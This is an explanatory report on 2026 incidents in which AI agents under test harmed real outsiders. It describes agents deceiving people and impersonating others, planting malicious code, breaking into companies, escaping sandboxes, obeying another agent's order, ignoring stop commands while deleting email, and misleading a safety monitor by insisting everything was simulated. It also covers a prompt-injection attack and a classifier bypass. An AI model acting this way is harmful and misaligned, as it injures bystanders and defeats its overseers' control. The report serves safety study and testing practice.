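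Mythos 5 had many later chances to reconsider. It needed an email address to register an account, thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. By then, a human contestant would probably have begun to wonder whether this was still an exercise. When the security firms' systems installed its package, the model took them for scripted characters.

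The internal research model was more careful. It ran tests to check whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack. It was the only model that stopped on its own because the target was real. In July, Anthropic noted that this was also the newest of the three models it had examined. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure.

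### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is roughly the same as a scaffold). On this view, somebody had left a connection open, and the models drew an arguably reasonable conclusion from being told they were offline.

In September, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also blamed two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could hurt somebody (recklessness).

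The change is based largely on a resampling experiment, in which researchers cut off the transcript of a run at a chosen step, edit what the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model attacked because it wrongly believed the internet wasn't real, stronger evidence that it is real should make the attack less common.

Clearer evidence that the target was real had no significant effect on what Mythos 5 did. The researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit itself to publishing the package, and added signs that it was dealing with a real system. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

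The researchers then added a line stating explicitly that the machine was connected to the public internet. With this line, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the model avoided targets it knew were real, but worrying that it needed such an explicit statement to do so.

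Another comparison suggests that Mythos 5 could have recognized without help that the systems were real. Researchers showed each result from the run, without the earlier conversation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model often didn't address the question. But the original model also called the evidence simulated 72 per cent of the time, so its failure to consider the question can't explain most of the gap.

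Opus 4.7 responded instead to being told that access was not permitted. More proof that the company was real made little difference, since the model had already identified it as real. It acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays, and in 67 per cent after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and in most of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct ban from the operator reduced it to zero. The missing statement of scope therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for Opus 4.7.

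The internal research model's decision to stop was unusual, and a tester could not have relied on it. When researchers replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic doesn't know how likely that was. The real company's name did have an effect, because the model never backed off when researchers replaced it with a fictional one.

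### How quickly a reminder fades

The resampling tests also measured how well an instruction limiting the model's scope keeps working during a long run. Researchers inserted a message into Mythos 5's transcript telling the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it must not interact with any others. When the message came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. It stopped in 55 per cent when there was one turn in between and in 40 per cent when there were three.

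The full run had almost 1,900 actions. A rule in the opening prompt might still have helped, because the model could have chosen a different plan from the start. In these replays, it was already well on its way to publishing the package. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions influence it more than an instruction from a few turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents.

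A model's false belief can mislead its monitor too. Anthropic tested a monitor, another Claude model, that reads transcripts afterwards and flags reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated convinced the monitor as well. When Anthropic removed those statements and showed the monitor only the messages and actions, it flagged about half.

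### The model, the test and the training

An open connection can cause an accident even if the model also behaved badly. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures, because one partner built all the exercises.

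The supply chain explains why the incidents cluster as they do, but this explanation understates Anthropic's responsibility. Anthropic wrote the prompt that left out the scope, and the command for giving up failed in Anthropic's own software. The supply chain also can't explain why models behave differently at the same point in the same transcript. When researchers replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing, most other Claude models declined to take the next step more than half the time. Mythos 5 declined in about 23 per cent of replays.

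Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it has two partial explanations. First, much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. Second, in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. The model was right that it was fake, but could still have learned a habit that is dangerous on a real one.

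The other explanation is Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting that. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks showed markedly less biased reasoning.

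### Newer models in a simulated repeat

Resampling puts a model in the middle of a run that another model may have started, so it provides little evidence of whether the model would have reached that point on its own. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that start from the beginning. In one of them, the only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a realistic but fake internet. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

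Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, a large improvement, but most of Anthropic's older models did better still. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, had a rate of 22 per cent, and the released version of Opus 4.6 had a rate of 21 per cent. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the rates haven't fallen steadily from one generation to the next.

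Anthropic advises against taking the absolute rates literally. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. Anthropic also used language models to grade many of its results and could not check every grade by hand.

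In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment as fake, but in 24 per cent of its severely harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. If there were signs of a simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read like a language model's, the conclusion was justified and the behaviour is less alarming. The same model might act more carefully on the real internet, or it might mistake that for a simulation too.

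### When a model thinks it is only a test

In Anthropic's hacking exercises, models used the belief that nothing was real as an excuse to behave worse. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test and so look safer than it is. A tester who tells an agent that everything is simulated, hoping for bolder behaviour, gives it the same excuse to behave worse, and has to be certain that the statement is true.

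Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A model that followed this advice would not have needed to determine whether PyPI was real before deciding against the upload.

Newer models seem to treat more situations as tests. According to figures cheema takes from Anthropic's documentation, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs of such suspicion in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. The figure counts only cases in which the suspicion appeared to influence a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether such suspicions make the model behave better or worse, or by how much. After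 the PyPI incident, it is reasonable to want that estimate, since a suspicious model might behave carefully in one test and recklessly in another.

### Independent evidence

Nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which changed its explanation within six weeks. It has published a lightly redacted Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least examine the incident that worries the company most.

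METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees, whom Anthropic will permit to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. No findings appear to be public yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. But they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report, so it isn't an independent check on what happened in the exercises.

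## A UK government test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic had believed its hacking exercises were offline. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the institute's agents used that access against real people and organisations.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test ran in the institute's own research environment, on virtual machines that kept the agents away from its other systems. No agent tried to break out of this sandbox or attack the institute, but the sandbox protected only the tester, as did the one around MJ Rathbun.

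### 122 runs on two practice networks

The institute was comparing a new cyber range, which is a simulated network built to resemble a real one, with a range already in use. It tested seven models across the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, and the developers' filters against hacking were off, as in Anthropic's exercises.

The institute later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

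These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was much more likely to leave the exercise, but they aren't reliable failure rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's other unsanctioned action was to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work and nobody appears to have connected to it.

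### Pressure on a software maintainer

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub and found an unrelated open-source project. It apparently mistook the project for part of the challenge and tried to get malicious code into it. The agent kept pressing a maintainer to accept the code, partly by posing as other people. When somebody publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from the institute's technical report.

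The warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters story. The agent used a second account to try to discredit him. Demir was not involved in the test and had no way of knowing that the agent he was arguing with was part of a government experiment.

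UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. If they had run it on an ordinary computer, the agent might have reached personal files. The institute says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

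AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* uses a broader sense of harm and lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. That seems right if harm includes an attempt to deceive someone and the time that person spends resisting it. In that sense, the test had harmed people before anyone ran the malicious code.

### A fast response to a late alert

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body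 confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

The response was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that the agent in the most serious case stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The shutdown may therefore have come too late to interrupt it. The proposed code also stayed open on GitHub until the developer closed it.

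The alert came from the institute's general security system, which was not designed to monitor the test. It reacted to data taking an unusual route. An agent that sent its deceptive messages over an ordinary web connection might not have triggered it, so the test could easily have gone on longer.

Before publishing its account on 4 August, the institute notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and helped inform the users the agents had contacted.

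### Whether the model knew the people were real

In August, the institute could not establish how far Mythos 5 understood that it was targeting real people. In one passage of its reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still appears to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise. The institute had seen only a summary of the model's reasoning by then, and it warned, according to DHInsights, that the summary might not faithfully reflect the model's thinking.

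In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) studied the case with access to full reasoning and unredacted transcripts. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. In a run this long, the software periodically replaces the earlier history with a summary to make room for the model to continue. The researchers inserted as many as 16 clarifications into this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

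Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognized that its conduct was being tested.

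Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that a proper exercise would never make it attack an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This is circular, because nobody had told it that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks encouraged it, though they had no access to the training details.

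The replays can't prove what the model believed in July, because they rely on its statements and an edited summary. But like Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, they suggest that better evidence alone would not have stopped Mythos 5.

### What the agents had not been told

The institute's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed:

- The agents had open internet access.
- The developers' filters against hacking were off.
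- No second AI model checked each action before it ran.
- A faulty prompt gave some agents a task that they could not finish within the stated rules.
- Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

The last factor is especially important because the institute had defined only part of the agents' scope in writing. OpenAI explains that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute meant everything else outside the range to be off limits too. The agents were allowed to go online, but the prompt did not explain how they could use the internet, and no rule prohibited them from manipulating people they found there.

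The institute says it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. This is understandable, since few people would tell a human contestant not to deceive strangers. But the institute already had reason to doubt that its agents would keep to the spirit of a test. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it published a post reporting cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

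An explicit ban would probably have helped a lot. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that already contained the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 replays, down from all 25. A ban in the original prompt might have worked better still, since testers normally put their rules there. Three failures in 25 is still worrying when each one targets a stranger, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

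The faulty prompt explains less of the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended, and the institute could not confirm that the fault made the behaviour worse. The filters also explain only part of it, because a filter built to block hacking would not necessarily stop a polite message from an invented person.

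### Realism and outbound access

The institute allowed internet access because a human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent without a connection may perform worse in a test than it would for a criminal. A government that relied on that result could underestimate the threat. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, calls the test "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring."

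The test's designers had not expected an agent to target real people with this sort of deception, and the institute had never seen one do so before. A sealed exercise would probably not have revealed it, much as a simulated shop would not have revealed the tungsten cubes.

However, the maintainer, the student and the other people the agents contacted had not agreed to take part. The institute could not have asked them in advance, because nobody knew whom an agent would choose. It rightly informed them afterwards, but by then the maintainer and the student, who did not know there was a test, had already provided the safety checks that the institute had left out.

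The case for realism also doesn't justify all the access the agents had. The institute wanted them to be able to download tools, which doesn't require them to open accounts, publish code or write to strangers. Downloading and posting are hard to separate on a site like GitHub, which people use for both, but a tester can supply copies of common tools or block posting there. Willison was most surprised that the institute had not restricted the network at all. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the agents could have solved both ranges without the open internet.

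Open internet access can also make a test less informative. If an agent spends more than a day trying to compromise an unrelated project, that time doesn't show how well it can attack the range. And if agents pass accounts and advice to one another through public websites, later runs no longer measure what one model can do alone.

Testers can also study this behaviour without internet access, at least once they know what to look for. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which another AI model played the outside world. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a party outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 per cent for Opus 5. The simulation reproduced the most serious behaviour many times without a real maintainer having to refuse anything.

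But sealed tests are becoming harder to interpret. The newer GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but it stated in 89 per cent of them that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so its behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the researchers were testing their alignment. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from this suspicion.

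When models see through simulations, testing on the open internet would be more realistic, but it would also expose outsiders to whatever the agent does. The institute is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and evaluators must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring that can block actions, including a separate model that checks them before they run, and extra checks that each task can be solved within its rules. DHInsights reports that the institute is scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

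These changes would have made the July incident less likely, but some risk remains if an agent can reach any site where people can read its messages. Other testers have yet to settle how much access is acceptable. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of internet access standards, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access from outside organisations testing its models.

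## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases. AI Village and MJ Rathbun have a row each because different people ran them.

| Case | Who could enter or give orders | What the agent could reach | Key limit | Who bore the harm | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first office shop | Anthropic staff and Andon Labs | Prices, Slack, web search, simulated email | System | The two companies and their staff | Customers and staff | About a day at most for the strangest episode |
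| Agents of Chaos | Invited researchers, plus anyone who emailed an agent | Its own machine, real email, the web, Moltbook | Instruction | Mostly owners and participants | Participants, owners, outside acquaintances | Minutes to days |
| AI Village, week of kindness | The organisers | Gmail, GitHub, the web | Instruction | People who received unwanted email | The recipients | Four days until the organisers banned it |
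| MJ Rathbun | One anonymous operator | GitHub, a public blog, the web | Instruction | Scott Shambaugh | Shambaugh | Same day |
| False tip to police | Anthropic | Random web pages and their forms | Instruction | Philadelphia police, slightly | Anthropic, in its logs | 72 days |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Anthropic | The open internet, by mistake | Neither (the intended system limit was missing) | Real organisations and at least one individual | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months |
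| UK government test | The institute | The open internet, on purpose | Instruction, incomplete | A maintainer, a student, other GitHub users | The student and maintainer, then the institute | Up to three days |

### Who can get in and what can get out

Controlling who enters a test does little to protect outsiders once the agent has outbound access. Anthropic's first office shop served a whole workforce, and its mistakes harmed no outsiders. In the two sets of hacking tests, only the testers gave the agents instructions, yet agents broke into companies and tried to deceive strangers. Those tests also used stronger models with their hacking filters off, which may explain part of the difference. But the false tip came from a small model doing a routine task, and there too only Anthropic gave the instructions.

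Agents of Chaos fits this claim least well. People prompted most of what its agents did, and an agent sent the false warning about "Haman Harasha" because a researcher posed as its owner. A reliable check on her account would have stopped the warning, even with no restrictions on the agent's email. So controlling entry matters when the harm begins with a person's instruction. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, and an invitation to a chat server establishes only that someone may join.

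### Low stakes for whom?

MJ Rathbun is the clearest case of a test with low stakes for the tester and high stakes for an outsider. The operator risked some computing fees, while Shambaugh had to defend his reputation. The Philadelphia tip did far less damage, but the tester knew just as little about what was at stake for others. The Associated Press reported that the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

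Project Vend fits this claim least well, because the losses stayed with the companies that had chosen to run the shop. The hacking exercises also fit it awkwardly, because the testers had wrongly expected the stakes to be low even for themselves. Anthropic had to stop all its hacking evaluations, and the UK institute cut off its users' access to the models after its own test.

How quickly anyone noticed a problem depended largely on whether a person was at the receiving end. Customers questioned the shopkeeper about its blazer, and Shambaugh answered the attack on him within hours. The false tip went to a spam folder and the break-ins hit servers that nobody was watching closely, so those took weeks or months to surface. UK AISI says its own monitoring raised the alarm because the agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If GitHub had been less strict, the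 institute might have learned of the attack later.

### What instructions leave out

The false tip is almost a textbook case of instructions failing to prevent something they don't mention, because the rules banned several actions but didn't mention forms. The UK test had a similar gap, since its prompt named the systems that agents could attack but gave no rules for dealing with people online.

MJ Rathbun fits this claim least well. Its one rule of conduct plainly covered a public attack on a volunteer, and if the operator's account is true, the agent broke the rule anyway. Mythos 5 also sometimes ignored explicit bans when researchers replayed its runs. The claim therefore overstates how reliable instructions are. Even if a tester fills every gap in the wording, the agent may still disobey.

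System limits can have gaps too. Willison describes an attack on Cortex, an agent made by the data company Snowflake. Cortex could run certain commands without human approval, including "cat", which normally just displays a file. An attacker hid instructions in a code repository that led the agent to run a "cat" command with a second command inside it, which downloaded and ran malicious software. Software enforced the list of safe commands, but the list identified commands by name and didn't account for what this one would do. Willison prefers to assume that an agent can do anything its process has permission to do, and to restrict the process from outside. A tester then has to decide which files and connections the agent needs, but doesn't have to foresee each harmful command.

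### Four causes

Ordinary mistakes include the invented payment account in the office shop, AI Village's idea that a sent email was a completed act of kindness, and the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the web page gave no description of the perpetrator. A private setting makes such mistakes less harmful, though no rarer, provided they stay inside it, because the people who see them know that an AI agent is at work and can correct it.

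Pressure from approved users caused most of the damage in Agents of Chaos and many of the discounts in Project Vend. A private setting keeps strangers from applying this pressure, but it doesn't stop people on the whitelist, who may push harder than strangers would because they know the deployment is only a test.

Persistence at a task drove the worst behaviour in the hacking tests, where agents kept going after the sensible routes had closed. A private setting doesn't reduce this persistence. On the scale of autonomy they use, Shapira and colleagues place their agents at a level where an agent can carry out well-defined subtasks but doesn't reliably recognise when a job is beyond it. An agent at the next level up would recognise this and hand the job to a person. If an agent at the lower level runs unsupervised, there is no person to notice that the job is beyond it.

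The last cause is a faulty set-up. Anthropic's exercises had an open connection, and one of them also contained a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 identified that it could publish a package under that name, and the only registry it could reach was the real one. The exercise had thus given the model both a reason and a way to act outside the test environment. Such faults aren't rare. When Anthropic later checked recent evaluations of unreleased models, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

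A private setting doesn't fix a faulty set-up and may make the fault more likely to go uncorrected, since people check less carefully when little seems to be at risk. UK AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, but it had judged open access acceptable in hacking tests of earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

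Several cases have more than one cause. In the UK test, persistence and a faulty prompt both contributed, and nobody can say how much each did. The MJ Rathbun case may not belong in this classification, because the operator may have ordered the attack, which would make the cause malice.

### Would better containment be enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tries to judge between two views. Many security specialists think AI companies only need better infrastructure, because engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work. Many alignment researchers reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will escape any sandbox, so developers have to make sure it doesn't want to do harm.

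Green's main evidence is OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server, and it rebuilt the machine without fixing a known flaw. Green agrees with the security camp that the companies haven't done containment properly, so nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, goes further. He believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped in this way, and that the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

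But Green doubts that repairing the sandboxes would be enough. A useful agent needs information, and every channel that brings information in can also carry something out. He compares this to a prison with perfect walls whose front gate stays open all day for visitors and parcels. Someone has to inspect the traffic, but there is far too much for people to read, so other models must do it. Green concludes that a guarded sandbox "is just another version of the alignment problem", because the developer has to trust the models that guard it.

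The evidence suggests that a guard model can be worth having without being reliable enough to use alone. Willison reports an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier decides whether the coding agent's actions are safe. Rehberger says the attack works 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier had let the program start and then blocked the command to end it. Anthropic, however, found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its hacking incidents, and that the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

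Green's third argument is that both camps overlook obedience. One of OpenAI's agents had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", then changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent like this can do harm just by accepting an order from someone with no right to give one, even if it has no bad intentions and no way out of its sandbox. Ash accepted such an order in Agents of Chaos.

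No agent in the six cases broke out of its own sandbox. Each time an agent affected outsiders, it used a connection that the tester had provided or failed to close. Green puts Anthropic's hacking incidents in a separate category for this reason, and calls an evaluation with direct internet access "kind of worse" than a defeated sandbox. Closing those connections would have prevented nearly all the harm to outsiders, whatever the models were inclined to do, so the security camp has the stronger argument for these cases.

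Isolation would also have made some of the tests impossible. AI Village can't organise a park clean-up without contacting anyone, and once an agent may write to people, its conduct matters. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers and wants Claude to behave properly when the others fail.

Unlike a developer, the owner of the friends' game server can't retrain the model, so containment is the layer that the owner controls. Containment is also easier on the game server, which is one machine that needs a few download sites. By contrast, Green quotes an OpenAI engineer on how hard it is to secure thousands of test environments that researchers keep changing. But even a narrow connection doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a package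 server that was their only permitted route to the internet.

### Small harms and useful lessons

Defenders of these tests can point out that the recorded harm was mostly small and that the tests exposed faults which the testers then addressed. A benchmark would probably not have taught anyone as much. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and it now tests for this. The UK test also exposed a new kind of deception. Some victims may have benefited too. Anthropic's models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, as the company reported in July, and a criminal could have used the same weaknesses.

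This is a good defence of Project Vend and of most of Agents of Chaos. It is weaker where the harm fell on outsiders, because they often limited it themselves. PyPI's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and in the UK test a wary maintainer and members of the public kept the harm small. The testers can take credit for what they learned, but hardly for protections they didn't provide, such as the spam filter in Philadelphia. How far these lucky outcomes generalise is a separate, statistical question.

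The defence also assumes that someone notices the fault. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January incident until August, and in the meantime exercises from the same outside firm led to the other three incidents. If someone had found the open connection in January, those three would probably not have happened. Noticing a fault isn't always enough, either. The engineer Alderson, who argues that "Detection is not containment", quotes Anthropic's admission that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Those environments stayed in use longer as a result.

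MJ Rathbun's operator, who kept the agent running after the attack and left the investigation to Shambaugh, can claim very little of this defence.

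## What an uneventful trial can and cannot show

When a low-stakes trial passes without trouble, the tester usually gives the agent a bigger job or access to a real account. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this in February 2026. Her OpenClaw agent had managed a practice inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When she let it work on her real inbox, it began deleting her email.

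### The practice inbox and the real one

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison reproduces, she says this had been working well on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was too big.

The size mattered because the emails filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The software then replaced the older text with a summary, a step called compaction that also occurred in the long runs of the UK test. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens this to saving a picture in a format that loses detail each time. The summary left out Yue's order to wait for permission, which she had given in the ordinary chat, but the agent still had the instruction to tidy the inbox.

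A practice inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have revealed this fault. Another month of practice would have been just as quiet.

Yue then used her phone to try to stop the agent. Within three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She had to run to the Mac mini it was working on and shut it down there.

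OpenClaw has an emergency stop. An ordinary program, separate from the model, checks incoming messages for certain phrases and ends the run when it finds one. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. About two days later, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so the earlier version probably did not recognise at least two of her three orders. The phrase must still be the whole message, according to OpenClaw's *FAQ*.

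Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, which may be too slow in an emergency. According to documentation OpenClaw published in June, the software passes such a message to the model between steps if it can, and otherwise holds it until the run ends. A command already running finishes first. The software may have worked differently in February, but this would explain how an agent could keep deleting email while its owner was shouting at it.

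The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary. One of the agent's commands mentioned moving mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of it. She called it a rookie mistake, but many people would have done the same after several good weeks.

### How much thirty quiet runs prove

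Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times without an incident. If every run has the same chance *p* of an incident and no run affects another, the chance that a single run has no incident is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* runs have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester doesn't know the incident rate *p*, but can work out how high it could be before *n* quiet runs would be surprising. Statisticians usually count a result as surprising if its probability is below 5 per cent, so the tester solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. When *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

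After 30 runs without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 10 per cent. If the agent caused an incident in one run out of ten, a tester would still see 30 runs without one about 4 per cent of the time.

The bound matters more once the agent is in regular use, because it will soon do many more runs than it did in the trial. The last column of this table assumes the worst rate consistent with the trial's results.

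| Quiet runs in the trial | Upper bound on the incident rate | Chance of at least one incident in the next 100 runs, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The true rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero. A tester may also have other reasons for confidence, such as thousands of people using the same product for the same job without complaint. But people rarely publish accounts of agents that did nothing unusual, and those who do may have set up their agents differently.

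The same reasoning gives the chance that a trial will reveal a known problem. If all *n* runs finish without incident with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, then at least one incident occurs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rate found in the UK government test, where 10 of 122 runs were affected, a trial of 20 runs would have an 82 per cent chance of including at least one incident. A tester would need about 35 runs for a 95 per cent chance, which is practical for a short task.

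Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006 when it first searched its hacking exercises. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would miss the problem about 96 per cent of the time, and would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. No hobbyist or small business will run an agent that many times before trusting it, so for failures this rare, the tester has to rely on limiting the damage.

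### Why real trials prove less than the formula suggests

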